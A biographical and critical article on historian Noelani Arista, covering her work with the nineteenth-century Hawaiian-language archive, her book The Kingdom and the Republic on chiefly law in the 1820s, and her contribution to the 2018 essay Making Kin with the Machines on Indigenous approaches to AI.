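# Noelani Arista: Historian of Hawaiʻi and Writer on Indigenous AI

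## Training and archival work at the University of Hawaiʻi, to 2020

Noelani Arista is a historian of Hawaiʻi and of the nineteenth-century United States. She is Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian). She taught at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, in Honolulu, before moving to McGill University in Montreal, where she directs the Indigenous Studies Program. She came to debates about artificial intelligence through her work on a very large body of writing in Hawaiian, mostly from the nineteenth century and mostly untranslated. According to her McGill staff profile, *Noelani Arista*, she wants to use machine learning to organise those sources in traditional Hawaiian ways, which would give more people access to the ʻike in them (knowledge and know-how, including what earlier generations passed on).

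### Education and career

When Arista was growing up in the 1970s and 1980s, most Hawaiian speakers were old. She left the Kamehameha Schools in Honolulu in 1986 and took up the language at college, as she recalls in BackStory's *Lost & Found*, an interview for an American history programme. Her BA (1992) and MA (1998), both from Mānoa, are in Hawaiian religion. Much of her training came from Hawaiian teachers outside her degree courses. The scholars' directory Women Also Know History lists Rubellite Kawena Johnson among those who taught her chant and literature, and Edith McKinzie among those she worked with on community projects.

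She went to Brandeis University in Massachusetts for her doctorate. The department told her that it trusted her Hawaiian and her knowledge of Hawaiian history, and that its job was to teach her the discipline. In Brandeis University's *A doctoral dissertation of unequal measure*, she also credits the historian David Hackett Fischer's advice to "write for, not against". She took this to mean she should find her own way to tell Hawaiian history and not spend the dissertation correcting other people's books.

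The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa hired Arista as an assistant professor in 2008, before she had finished her PhD. She received the degree in 2010 for *Histories of Unequal Measure*, a study of Hawaiian government and law in the first decades of contact with Europeans and Americans. The dissertation won the Society of American Historians' Allan Nevins Prize, awarded for the year's best-written doctoral dissertation on a significant subject in American history. In 2013–14 she held a fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, at the McNeil Center for Early American Studies according to the Hawaii Book and Music Festival's *Noelani Arista*. A short biography by Allard-Neptune confirms that she was promoted to associate professor in 2018. Her first book, *The Kingdom and the Republic*, appeared at about the same time. When BackStory interviewed her, she was the first and only member of Mānoa's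 history department who could read and speak Hawaiian fluently.

### The Hawaiian-language archive

The American missionaries who landed in 1820 belonged to a Boston society that believed people should receive the Bible in their own language. They brought printing presses and learned Hawaiian, and by 1826, according to the Hawaiian culture site Kumukahi, they had standardized its alphabet. Hawaiians called reading, writing and print palapala, and adopted it very quickly.

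In *Ka Waihona Palapala Mānaleo*, her chapter in Ballantyne, Paterson and Wanhalla's *Indigenous Textual Cultures* (2020), Arista stresses that formal teaching in the priestly schools had ended only in 1819. Those schools worked under kapu, which means both a chief's legal pronouncement or restriction and the rules that control access to knowledge. The aliʻi, the chiefs who governed the islands, sent their own trained experts to learn palapala. So the first Hawaiians to write history were also the last to go through the old training of priests and chiefly attendants. They wrote down genealogies, ceremonies and histories of a kind that in many other colonised places died with the people who had memorised them.

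Newspapers are the best-known part of the archive. More than a hundred Hawaiian-language titles appeared between 1834 and 1948, and the longest-running, *Ka Nupepa Kuokoa*, lasted sixty-six years. The papers printed foreign news, new laws and notices about stray animals alongside serialised histories, chants, and arguments over taxes or the conduct of chiefs. The archive also includes books, the constitutions and treaties of the Hawaiian Kingdom, court records in two languages, health department minutes, private letters, journals and handwritten books of genealogy.

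Estimates of the size of the Hawaiian-language corpus differ. Arista (2010), in *I ka mo‘olelo nō ke ola*, put it at more than a million printed pages, 125,000 of them from newspapers, whereas the University of Hawaiʻi Foundation's *100 Years of Hidden Knowledge* (2017) gives 1.5 million pages for the newspapers alone. The difference seems to come from paper size, since Kamehameha Schools' *Digital Collections* equates about 125,000 newspaper pages with 1.5 million letter-size sheets. Arista (2020), in *Ka Waihona Palapala Mānaleo*, calls the corpus the largest in any Indigenous language of native North America and "possibly" of the Polynesian Pacific, where much has also been written in Māori.

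The Hawaiʻi State Archives and the Hawaiian Mission Children's Society Library hold many of the papers and families keep others, but Arista's research also took her to Massachusetts and England. She told the University of Hawaiʻi's news service that there is probably an archive wherever trade, religion, family or labour once tied a place to Hawaiʻi. Readers can search many of the newspapers online in the Papakilo database. Bishop Museum's *He Aupuni Palapala* describes an ongoing project to record the condition of every surviving newspaper page in Hawaiʻi's public collections and rescan the clearest.

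### Why historians missed it

In 1896, three years after the overthrow of the kingdom, a law made English the language of instruction in every school, public or private. Within a few generations, most people could no longer read what their great-grandparents had published in Hawaiian. Many Hawaiians now blame the missionaries for this. Arista thinks they are wrong to do so, because the early missionaries taught in Hawaiian and it was largely their descendants, with other foreigners, who overthrew the kingdom. She also notes that King Kamehameha IV had argued for English-language schools decades before the law.

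Historians then worked from what they could read. Ralph Kuykendall, whom the American territorial government hired to write the standard three-volume history, knew no Hawaiian. Later scholars relied on a few translations, mainly of four nineteenth-century Hawaiian authors: Davida Malo, Samuel Kamakau, John Papa ʻĪʻī and Kepelino. The Hawaiian-language scholar Puakea Nogelmeier calls this a "discourse of sufficiency", the assumption that a few translated works can stand for nearly a century of Hawaiian writing. Arista estimates that probably 95 percent of the material in libraries and archives remains untranslated, though she gives no count. Ethnographers did read the Hawaiian texts, but they were looking for momi (pearls), pieces of authentic tradition that they took out of context.

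In her chapter in the volume by Ballantyne and colleagues, Arista treats this as a failure of scholarly practice. Historians of other Native peoples have invented ingenious methods for coping with a lack of sources, and scholars of Hawaiʻi borrowed those methods even though they had no such lack. Her example of what scholars missed comes from her years as a graduate student, when she spent Saturday mornings with fellow students and native speakers summarising old newspapers, article by article. In the papers for 1845 she found petitions from Hawaiians asking Kamehameha III not to let so many foreigners swear the oath and take government office. She told BackStory that the petition drive was "not in any narrative". In the schoolbook account, Hawaiians went along with each step towards annexation.

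### The laments project

She learned to handle this material as a junior member of a team. Kanikau are laments that were once chanted to send a dead person's soul to the ancestors. In the nineteenth century, Hawaiians began sending them to newspapers in great numbers. A University of Hawaiʻi group led by Rubellite Kawena Johnson began collecting them in 1998. When Leidemann reported on the work in *Hawaiian chants of life and death* (2001), the group had found, translated and annotated nearly 500. In one from 1875, a fisherman's widow remembers huddling with her husband on the reef while squalls passed, and offers a million dollars for his return.

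Leidemann names Arista as one of the researchers, though Arista describes her part modestly in her own note on the project. For three years she was an assistant who found chants on microfilm, copied them and passed them to three senior translators, who eventually invited her to translate as well. In 2020 she still described herself as a junior on the project.

The laments contain many facts, in a form that historians seldom count as evidence. They give genealogies and dates of death, and above all they list places, each with its own wind, rain or plant. The chant for Timoteo Haʻalilio, a Hawaiian envoy who died on the way home from a diplomatic mission, includes farewells to the hala (pandanus) groves of Kahuku and the Kūkalahale wind of Honolulu. Arista suggests using such lists with digital mapping to recover recently forgotten place names.

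The laments also require a reader who can follow kaona, the layers of meaning in Hawaiian verse. In *Kanikau* (2021), Kimura, a student whom Arista mentored, logged their place phrases in a spreadsheet and noticed that hala can also mean to pass away, so a line about the scent of hala at Kekele may also be about the dead person. Kimura cautions that newspapers came to charge for printing laments, and that an 1860 article suggested a composer needed some social standing to be published. Arista is right that people of very different social positions wrote laments, but an editor had to accept the ones that were printed and, later, someone had to pay for them.

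### Context before translation

Arista describes her method in the 2010 essay. She first identifies the text's genre, which might be a prayer, a name song, a lament, or a moʻolelo (a history, story or authoritative speech handed down in succession). She reads other examples until she knows the conventions and can tell when a writer is bending them. Then she picks out the words and phrases that seem important and searches newspapers and manuscripts for earlier and later uses, which she calls "stacking usage". The printing date doesn't reliably show how old the wording is, because a writer may be recording what someone said generations before. She therefore looks for phrases such as *wahi a* ("according to") and *ua ʻōlelo ʻia* ("it was said"), which show that an account came by word of mouth and help her avoid merging separate accounts.

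A translation made before this work can be seriously wrong. For example, *wai* means fresh water and *waiwai* means wealth, and a reader who does not connect the two words will miss part of an argument about who may use a stream.

Arista learned some of this by performing. From 1998 to 2004 she was a chanter at yearly ceremonies where visiting groups announced in verse who they were and where they came from. She had to catch the important names and compose a chant in reply. Archival work was slower. Her essay mentions a new tool from Harvard and Google that charted how often a word appeared in digitised books in English, French, German, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. She wrote that scholars of Hawaiian had to catalogue word use from their own reading.

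Arista reads English documents in the same way. She found what she takes to be a trace of a well-known Hawaiian proverb, "in speech there is life, in speech there is death", in a mission letter of 1827. The proverb is now a motto for Hawaiian-language schools. The missionary William Richards, facing a libel charge from the British consul, had appeared before the ʻaha ʻōlelo, a council of chiefs in which spoken words carried the force of law. He told the chiefs, "With you is my life, and with you my death". Arista infers that the proverb was originally about law and the power of a chief's words over a person's life.

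Arista's inference is attractive but has little evidence behind it. Richards's words survive only in English, and she had not yet made a full search for the proverb. As a Congregational minister, Richards would also have known the biblical verse that puts death and life in the power of the tongue. However, he said that his life and death lay with the chiefs who were judging him, which is closer to her reading than to the Bible's.

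The other half of Arista's method is reading the letters Hawaiians wrote to one another, which historians often pass over in favor of accounts in English. She told the University of Hawaiʻi that the history she could write surprised her once she read these letters alongside what foreigners had written in Hawaiian and English. She wants one history that uses all the sources, rather than a "native perspective" added to an existing story.

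### Speech in print

Arista's method rests on a claim that Hawaiians used writing to extend oral practice. She holds that the spread of reading did not end memorising and reciting. In her chapter for Ballantyne and colleagues, she writes that there are many stories of people reading newspapers aloud while trained listeners memorised the text and carried it to others. New compositions still had to sound right to readers who knew the old genres. Malo's lament for the chief Kaʻahumanu, first printed in 1834, was reprinted several times, and later composers may have borrowed its lines to lend weight to their own. Arista allows, though, that the phrases may have been common to all chants for chiefs.

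Arista therefore proposes "ear-witnessing" as a companion to eyewitness testimony. Hawaiian experts judged an account by who had taught it to the speaker and how strict the training was, and a historian who looks only for eyewitnesses will throw out good evidence. Not everyone thinks print was so good for oral tradition. Leidemann mentions Hawaiian scholars who feel that publishing a chant lessens its power, and Arista herself leaves open whether a chant quoted in print kept the mana (power, life force or prestige) it had gained in performance.

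Both terms are in the title of Arista's 2018 article *Moʻolelo and Mana*, which Shekon Neechie's *Noelani M. Arista* lists among her works. The article is about how Hawaiian history travelled from Hawaiʻi to the United States between 1836 and 1843, the years when that history was first printed. In 1838 students at Lahainaluna, a mission seminary, and their teacher Sheldon Dibble published the 116-page *Ka Mooolelo Hawaii*. A bibliographer quoted in Native Books' *Ka Mooolelo Hawaii* calls it the first Hawaiian history written and published in Hawaiʻi. The students drew mostly on oral sources. Lyon (2020), in *Malo, Emerson, and the “Sins” of Hawaiians*, thinks Malo was apparently the main contributor. Malo had been a counsellor to chiefs, so the book drew on someone with oral training even though it came from a mission school.

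*Ka Waihona Palapala Mānaleo* gives a later and fuller example from 1873, when sugar planters wanted a treaty that would let their crop into the United States duty-free. The proposal under discussion was to cede Puʻuloa, now better known as Pearl Harbor, in return. English-language sources focus on this bargain. In the Hawaiian papers, Arista found a man named Napoliana protesting that he had never signed the petition for cession on which his name appeared. She also found a chant from Kauaʻi addressed to Bribery. She hears the word "liars" in its refrain, *lae-a*, though her own translation renders it only as a sound.

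Kamakau joined in with an essay whose title, with its repeated sounds of *hui*, *hihihi* and *kui*, is meant to be heard. He addresses the experts as if they were present, lists the times since 1791 that foreigners had tried to buy shoreline from the chiefs, and warns that the life and death of the people lie in the mouth of one man, who is silencing them. This seems to be the old proverb, written in Hawaiian by a Hawaiian historian about the speech of a king, and it supports Arista's reading more firmly than Richards's letter does.

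The usual Hawaiian term for the archive is *waihona palapala kahiko*, a repository of old manuscripts. Arista's title changes the last word to *mānaleo*, native speaker, because she wants Hawaiians who mourn the loss of their elders' voices to see that many of those voices are on paper. Language teachers could recover hundreds or even thousands of words there. But she is blunt that ancestry does not give anyone the skill to do this, and that a reader of these sources need not be Kanaka Maoli. She calls the current idea that "to be is to know" corrosive, because Hawaiian schools of knowledge always demanded years of listening, repetition and recitation. The archives need "adequately trained scholars", who were still few in 2020, and the method she had worked out for them is slow.

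## The Kingdom and the Republic, 2019

In her first book, *The Kingdom and the Republic*, Arista applies this slow method to the 1820s, when the chiefs of Hawaiʻi had to deal with American missionaries, sandalwood merchants and whaling crews all at once. She argues that the chiefs made and enforced the law. Most histories of the period give a different account, even though the country had its own king and council.

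Goodreads lists the book as first published on 18 December 2018, while De Gruyter's catalogue dates the e-book to 14 January 2019. The publisher's description mistakenly gives 1823 as the year the first American missionaries arrived. They came in 1820, as Arista writes in her introduction. The mistake may have arisen because William Richards, the missionary at the centre of her story, arrived in 1823.

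### The account she opposes

In the older account, Hawaiian law ended in 1819. Kamehameha I, who had united the islands by war, died that year. Within months, two of his widows and his heir, Liholiho, abolished the ʻai kapu, the religious rules on who could eat what and with whom, and had the temples destroyed. According to this account, the missionaries found a people without law or religion, supplied both, and over the next two decades guided the converted chiefs towards a constitution. Arista finds that this story rests on the premises that Hawaiians could not govern themselves and that the end of the ʻai kapu left them with no law or government.

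She rejects both. In *I ka ʻōlelo nō ke ola* (2012), written for Legal History Blog, she argued that kapu survived as a form of law after 1819, and that the chiefs later wrote many kapu into kānāwai, their published laws.

Critics of colonialism had also accepted much of the older account. In *Captive Women in Paradise 1796–1826*, Arista (2011) cites both Lawrence Fuchs, who in 1961 described missionary descendants as "born to rule", and the Hawaiian scholars Jonathan Osorio and Noenoe Silva, who oppose that view. She says all three credit the missionaries with great influence over lawmaking from 1825. One result is that historians date American colonialism in Hawaiʻi to 1820, although the Americans there governed no one at the time. She is less critical of Kuykendall, whose standard history at least describes the adoption of law as a negotiation.

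The book covers 1810 to 1828. Its early chapters deal with the sandalwood trade, in which chiefs and Boston merchants understood debt differently, and with New England, where stories about Hawaiian converts prepared the public for a mission before any missionaries sailed. The later chapters follow one case to its end.

### Leoiki, the kapu and the attacks

In March 1825 William Buckle, captain of the English whaler *Daniel IV*, left Maui with a young woman named Leoiki. She belonged to the household of Wahinepiʻo, the island's governor. Wahinepiʻo took ten gold doubloons, about 160 dollars, from Buckle and made him promise to bring Leoiki back at the end of the voyage, some eight months later.

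Sometime between March and October, the chiefs pronounced a kapu forbidding women to go out to foreign ships for prostitution. They had already been considering one. In November 1824, Kaʻahumanu's sister ʻŌpiʻia had told the missionary Hiram Bingham that a ban would come "when the chiefs generally agree to it". In Arista's reading, the sale of Leoiki persuaded the chiefs to impose the kapu, which they meant partly as a rebuke to Wahinepiʻo.

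When the *Daniel* returned to Lahaina in October, no women came out to it. The crew blamed Richards, who ran the mission station there, and spent several days threatening to kill him and burn down his house. Buckle told Richards that all would be quiet if he let the women come. According to Young's *Buckle, Wahinepio and Leoiki* (2023), the chiefs surrounded the mission with two hundred armed men, and fifteen sailors marched up the hill but turned back after seeing the bayonets.

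The second attack came from the United States Navy. The *Dolphin*, the first American warship to visit, reached Honolulu in January 1826 under Lieutenant John Percival, who was to press the chiefs for the sandalwood they owed American merchants. When Percival asked who had ordered women to stay off the ships, the chiefs told him it was the king and Kaʻahumanu, the regent. He still raged at the missionaries and threatened to tear down their houses. A week later his crew attacked the mission and the home of the high chief Kalanimoku. The chiefs lifted the kapu until the *Dolphin* sailed in May, then restored it. In 1827 the crew of another English whaler fired cannon at Richards's house.

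Percival's exchange with the chiefs is useful to Arista because it shows a foreigner being told who made the rule and refusing to believe it. But the account comes from the journal of Elisha Loomis, the mission's printer. The missionaries' board had warned them to keep out of politics, so they had a reason to record that the order was not theirs. A letter in Hawaiian from the chief Hoapili to Kaʻahumanu, dated 24 October 1827, is better evidence. In it, Hoapili reminds her of a decision they had made together, writing that "we have said" prostitutes may not go to the ships.

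### The libel complaint

Richards had reported the first attack to his mission board in Boston, whose magazine, the *Missionary Herald*, printed his account in February 1827. *A Case Study of a Piracy Charge against Captain William Buckle* (Creed and Hanson 2008) reproduces the passage about Leoiki. Richards calls her one of his most promising pupils and says that her chief sold her for 160 dollars and that she sent three messengers begging him to get her released. Five of his colleagues went further in a joint letter, which the magazine had printed the previous July, and said that Buckle had bought "a female slave".

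That was a dangerous claim to make about a British captain, because Britain had outlawed the slave trade in 1807. In November 1827 the British consul, Richard Charlton, wrote to Richards that if the story was true, Buckle had committed piracy and would have to go home for trial. Richards replied that he had never accused Buckle of buying a woman in order to enslave her. After Charlton sent him the printed article, Richards admitted that it was "very nearly a faithful transcript from my journal". Buckle called the whole account a libel, written to get donations from gullible readers in New England.

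### The council and the printed laws

The chiefs summoned the missionaries to Oʻahu, where an ʻaha ʻōlelo considered the complaint. Arista says it met for several days in December 1827, while Creed and Hanson date the hearing to 26 November.

Boki, the governor of Oʻahu, and another chief, Manuia, wrote that the dispute was between two foreigners, who should settle it themselves. Kaʻahumanu wanted to protect Richards and asked her adviser Davida Malo what to do. He answered that a messenger is not responsible for the message, according to *Early Western Diminishment of the Hawaiian Women's Rights* (Creed and Hanson, 2008), which takes the answer from Kamakau's history. Richards admitted to the council that he had written the letter and asked what followed from that. After a long silence, Hoapili said that everyone knew of the sale, and that if talking about it was a crime, they were all guilty.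 The chiefs then dropped the matter, and Buckle sailed on 26 December.

By then the chiefs had moved on to general legislation. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 8, 1827* quotes the journal of the missionary Levi Chamberlain, who recorded that the chiefs met on 1 December to discuss laws against crime and invited Bingham to attend. According to the Punahou Bulletin's *Troubled Times*, Boki insisted that any laws needed England's approval. Kuakini, the governor of Hawaiʻi Island, answered that if England gave them laws, it would also send men to enforce them, and "we shall forever be their servants". Kaʻahumanu and most of the chiefs sided with Kuakini.

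Accounts differ on which laws the chiefs passed. A passage quoted by Images of Old Hawaiʻi says they adopted three laws, against murder, theft and adultery, to take effect in March 1828. They printed three more, on rum selling, prostitution and gambling, for people to learn about before any decision. The University of Hawaiʻi page describes two proclamations dated 8 December, one with five laws and one with an added law against adultery. Arista's 2011 article says that by 1827 the spoken kapu on prostitution had become a published law carrying a fine. If the prostitution law was still only a proposal that December, her date is slightly too early. On 14 December the young king, Kaʻahumanu and Boki told an assembly of Hawaiians and foreigners to obey the new laws.

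### Kapu as law

Kuykendall called that assembly the beginning of formal legislation by the chiefs. In Arista's account, the chiefs had been legislating all along by speaking, and printed law gave them a way to govern foreigners as well. Richards explained the old system in a letter of 1829. Any chief could lay a kapu, which bound that chief's own people, and a kapu from the king or a regent bound everyone in the islands. Foreign sailors did not belong to any chief's people, so the chiefs punished the women who went to the ships but not the sailors. Arista describes the legal changes of the decade as "Hawaiian responses to 'colonial' disorder", which reverses the older account.

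Arista argues that the sailors' defiance of the kapu caused Hawaiian law to be written down, yet she dates the first printed laws to 1823, two years before the kapu. Her 2011 article also cites a printed notice from March 1822 warning ships' masters that rioting sailors would be locked in the fort until someone paid thirty dollars for each. The chiefs were therefore already using print to control foreigners in port. The conflict of 1825 to 1827 more plausibly led them to move from harbour regulations to a criminal law for everyone.

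Arista had been working on the case for years. Shekon Neechie lists her 2009 article *Listening to Leoiki: Engaging Sources in Hawaiian History*. Her 2011 article set out the argument about kapu that the book extends to the whole system of government. The article begins with James Michener's novel *Hawaii* (1959), in which the islands wait through the centuries like women waiting for men. Arista traces the refrain to the mission's motto, a verse from Isaiah in which "the isles shall wait for his law". In reply, she looks for women who were not waiting. In April 1825 an English whaling captain whom Loomis calls only "Capt. B." tried to take a young woman named Polly Holmes on a cruise. He was apparently not Buckle, who had sailed in March. Holmes fled to Kalanimoku, who refused the captain's money and said she would not go without her own consent. The captain then offered another family eight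 hundred dollars for their eldest daughter, and her mother asked whether he thought they would sell her "like a hog".

Arista's main historical argument in the article is that a kapu on women's sexual relations was already an old political tool when the chiefs used it in 1825. In the late 1790s the chief Keʻeaumoku, dying in an epidemic, warned Kamehameha that only Kaʻahumanu, who was Kamehameha's wife and Keʻeaumoku's daughter, could threaten his rule. Kamehameha then placed a kapu on her body, under which any man who slept with her would die. Arista argues that he acted less from jealousy than because Kaʻahumanu had the rank and family ties to make a rival into a king.

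The two cases are not very alike. Kamehameha's kapu covered one powerful woman and threatened the men, whereas the later one covered women in general and punished them. But the comparison predates Arista. Malo made it in 1827 while advising Kaʻahumanu about Richards, so at least one trained expert of the time understood the new rule in terms of the old one.

Kaʻahumanu, once the subject of such a kapu, became the main enforcer of this one. In February 1826, a crowd brought her a woman caught coming off a ship, and the woman's lover pleaded to keep her. Kaʻahumanu told him he could if he married the woman, but he refused and left alone. That June, the chiefs assembled the people of Lahaina on the beach to watch a thief and a woman who had repeatedly defied the kapu leave by canoe for exile on Kahoʻolawe. Arista points out that female chiefs could not judge and punish in public like this before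 1819.

How far this defeats the older account depends on what "making law" means. Arista convincingly separates influence from authority. The missionaries had wanted the ban and had talked to the chiefs about it, but they could neither pronounce a kapu nor punish anyone for breaking it. She concedes more about the law's content than she admits in her conclusion, since she calls the kapu "a formal recognition of Christian moral law" but also denies that it was of foreign Christian origin. The legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, with whom Arista disagrees, treats the religious law of the 1820s and the later adoption of Anglo-American law as a single process. Merry could still be right about where the rules came from even if Arista is right about who was in charge.

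### What Richards said to the chiefs

Richards had lived in the islands for only four years when he defended himself before the council. In *An Excerpt From The Kingdom and the Republic*, Arista credits him with an understanding of Hawaiian political speech that few of his colleagues had shown. He begins by accepting the chiefs' authority over the missionaries, "for you are our chiefs". He says that he has left his own country and cannot claim the protection of its laws. If he has broken Hawaiian law, he says, "you alone are my judges". He then tells the chiefs that his life and his death are with them, adapting the proverb that life and death are in speech.

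Richards adapts the proverb so that the life at stake is his own. Arista thinks this was a shrewd move in Hawaiian power politics, though it can sound like grovelling. By appealing to the mana of the chiefs' speech, he reminded them that it was their job to judge his letter, and to do so by the precedents of earlier chiefs, which left no role for a British consul.

Richards had good reason to talk this way, since the alternative was British justice and several of the chiefs in front of him were Christians. His speech is therefore weak evidence of what he believed about Hawaiian sovereignty. But he was choosing his words to save himself, so they are much better evidence of what he expected to work, and fairly good evidence of who held power in the room.

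For the same reason, Arista will not sort the history into a "native perspective" and a "missionary perspective". Richards, a New England minister, argued from a Hawaiian precept but mixed in imported notions such as "acquit" and "condemn". The other people in the case did not divide by nationality either. An American officer threatened American missionaries, and Boki looked to England while Kuakini warned against it. Arista prefers to describe a "coalescence" of worlds of words, in which people partly understood one another, and both their understanding and their mistakes had consequences.

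Her objection extends to historians on her own side, such as Silva and Kamanamaikalani Beamer, who had answered the older account by showing that Hawaiians had "agency", meaning that they acted for themselves. Arista values this work, especially its use of Hawaiian sources. But she thinks the word "agency" keeps the old opposition between active Europeans and passive natives and merely moves Hawaiians to the active side. She would rather ask what the chiefs thought they were doing. They treated moʻolelo as a store of precedents, so a historian has to know which precedents they had in mind.

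### Was Leoiki sold?

Victoria Creed and Isaaca Hanson, a descendant of Leoiki, dispute the story on which the case rests. They argue that the doubloons were a marriage gift and a guarantee of Leoiki's return. In 1827, Leoiki and Buckle both denied the sale. They appear in land records as a married couple. Leoiki later held land on three islands, and their son sat on King Kalākaua's Privy Council.

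Most of this evidence is about Leoiki's later life. It shows that she did not live as a slave, but not what Wahinepiʻo took the money for in March 1825. The denials also came when admitting a sale could have put the father of her child on trial for piracy. The testimony on the other side is also problematic because Richards collected it himself from chiefs allied with Kaʻahumanu. One of them, Hoapiliwahine, reasoned that "where there is payment there is purchase", and nobody denies the payment. It is harder to say whether Leoiki wanted to go. Richards wrote that she had begged him for help, but Chamberlain reported that she denied it.

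Creed and Hanson count more than thirty later works that repeat the mission's version. Arista's method for studying this kind of repetition is to follow a striking phrase through newspaper reprints and books to see when one version of a story came to be accepted as fact. In the introduction to her book she puts Buckle's "purchase" in quotation marks once, but elsewhere she treats the sale as fact, drawing on Hawaiian-language depositions that she says historians had not used. Her argument about law holds whether or not the sale took place, because Hoapili and others plainly believed it had. Her suggestion that the kapu also protected women from captains and chiefs would be weaker if Leoiki went willingly, though Polly Holmes's flight would still support it.

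### Reception

The *American Historical Review*, in a passage reprinted with the 2021 paperback of *The Kingdom and the Republic*, praised the book for resisting the habit of reading history backwards to find the roots of domination. The review also criticized the framing for playing down the British, who drove events as often as the Americans did. This criticism is fair, since the title pairs Hawaiʻi with the United States, but the captain, the consul and the statute in the central case were all British, as were two of the three crews that attacked the missions. The *Journal of New Zealand and Pacific Studies* called the book a "stimulating read". StrategyPage's *Book Review* wrongly presents it as a history running to annexation in 1898, though the book stops seventy years earlier.

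The Native American and Indigenous Studies Association gave *The Kingdom and the Republic* the prize for the best first book of 2019 in the field. The committee singled out Arista's use of Hawaiian-language sources and her interpretation of political and legal speech. She told the University of Hawaiʻi that she hoped the award would make Hawaiian students think "that they can do what I am doing".

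## First writing on artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2020

In 2015, while finishing *The Kingdom and the Republic*, Arista started a Facebook group called 365 Days of Aloha to reach people who would never visit an archive. Tourism had reduced aloha to "love, hello and goodbye". To restore its other senses, such as regard, intimacy and respect, she posted a word a day with songs, chants and proverbs.

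Short definitions were not enough, so Arista began adding photographs, video and recordings of chant and hula. She also asked the group to correct her mistakes. Three years later, in *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues 2018), she described herself as "imagining I was training a virtual audience". She meant a human audience, but she had run into the same need for context as in the archive.

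In 2017 and 2018 Arista worked on the Hawaiian-language video games He Au Hou ("a new era"). She also worked on two video game workshops in Honolulu with Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, who is Hawaiian, Cherokee and Samoan. Lewis (2020) writes in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* that the two had been discussing how Kānaka Maoli could express their culture through digital technology when a call went out for essays on AI. Arista forwarded the call to Lewis and suggested it as a place for their ideas.

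In The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), Lewis recalls that he and his doctoral student Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, had been reading about kinship with non-humans. The Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis joined them as the fourth author.

### Making Kin with the Machines

The contest invited responses to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto that Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had published in November 2017. Ito criticised people he called Singularitarians, who think the world is knowable and that computers will be able to simulate it. He proposed "extended intelligence" instead and stressed that everything is connected.

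The four authors agreed about the connections but thought Ito had not followed the idea through, because he still praised design guidelines that put human well-being first. They proposed a wider "circle of relationships" in which robots, programs and AI would count as kin. The *Journal of Design and Science* published their essay in July 2018. It was one of ten winning entries, according to the biography printed with Arista's 2019 post *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*.

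Arista, Pechawis and Kite each write a first-person part of the essay, between a shared introduction and conclusion. They warn that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing and that none of them speaks for a whole people. Arista appears as "Author 2".

### AI as ʻĀIna

Arista builds her part on the moʻolelo (story) of Hāloa, the stillborn child of Wākea, the sky father, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani. The kalo (taro) plant, the main food of Hawaiians, grew from Hāloa's buried body. His parents then had a second child, whom they also named Hāloa. As kalo, the elder Hāloa fed his younger brother and all the generations that followed. Kalo is therefore an elder relative that feeds people, and they treat it with respect in return. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a paste made from kalo, is on the table. Arista cites the story from a 1929 Hawaiian-language newspaper in the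 Papakilo database.

Arista capitalises two letters of ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, to make ʻĀIna, and proposes that people treat AI as they would anything that nourishes and supports them. The pun is an example of kaona, or layered meaning.

She then offers pono as a way to judge whether the relationship is good. Pono means what is correct, balanced and beneficial for everyone in a relationship. In 1843, when Hawaiian rule resumed after a British naval officer's brief occupation, Kamehameha III declared that pono perpetuates the life of the land. Arista takes this to mean that one can assess the quality of life only through the health of both land and people. She says this makes it very hard to reduce pono to "a measure of one" or to put an individual's benefit ahead of the relationship. A system that pleased its users and enriched its owner but exhausted a river would fail her test.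 She adds that Hawaiians have long judged conduct by what Ito calls "flourishing".

Her sharpest criticism is that people currently imagine AI as a tool or a slave, which increases the mana and wealth of its developers alone. She calls this "a decidedly one-sided power relationship" that upsets the pono between humans and AI and among humans, and threatens what the earth can sustain.

Arista ends with aloha, which she treats as a moral discipline. Her example is the Facebook group, where she practised *aʻo aku aʻo mai*, teaching and learning in both directions. She argues that people need enough humility to learn from new things, including AI.

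The argument about mana is stronger than the one about kinship and doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks AI is only software can still accept that a few developers gain most of the power from it. The kinship claim needs more support. In the story of Hāloa, people owe the kalo care because it is their elder brother and because it has fed them. Arista gives no comparable genealogy for AI and doesn't show that it nourishes anyone. She is describing what AI ought to become if people are to treat it as ʻĀIna.

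In their shared conclusion, the authors give another reason for restraint. Scientists and preachers once declared their peoples non-human, and the authors argue that keeping human-like slaves corrupts every human relationship, including the master's own. This would be a reason not to treat AI as a slave even if it had no inner life.

### The Cree and Lakota arguments

Pechawis and Kite make different arguments, which should not be attributed to Arista. Pechawis assumes a future in which machines are conscious. The Plains Cree language sorts things into animate and inanimate, but the categories can shift: certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them. Both animate and inanimate things have a place in the circle of kinship. He is less afraid of a rogue AI than of anonymous systems that work for governments and corporations and repeat the values behind colonisation. One remedy would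 be for Indigenous people to build AI themselves, but he notes that they make up only about 5 percent of the population in Canada and 2 percent in the United States.

Kite sets aside the question of machine intelligence. In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that can speak and know things, and computers are made of materials from the earth. In this view humans cannot create spirits, so she asks whether the machines already contain some. For her, a relationship with AI includes a relationship with the mines that supply the materials for its parts. Kite comes closer to giving AI a genealogy than Arista does in her part.

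Pechawis also reports that when he raised the idea in early 2018 at a dinner party of mostly Native friends from several nations, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote in an email of being wary "simply because AI has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, the Cree language keeper who advised Pechawis, was more open. He immediately considered which words one would use for an AI that was a younger sibling or an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one into his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", and explained that he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. He also expected many Cree people to refuse outright.

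The guest's objection is close to Arista's own complaint about developers. But because of how companies make AI, the guest would keep it out of the family, while Arista would change the relationship.

### What a builder would still need to know

The authors say they do not know whether such frameworks can "scale" into general guidelines for ethical relationships with AI. They also expect that turning the concepts into hardware requirements and software specifications will be a long process.

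Someone trying to build a system from Arista's part would soon run into trouble, because she does not say whether the relative is a trained model, each running copy of it or the whole business around it. She also does not say who decides whether the relationship is pono, over what period, or what should happen if it is not. If people owe AI reciprocity, a developer would want to know whether retraining it or switching it off breaks the obligation.

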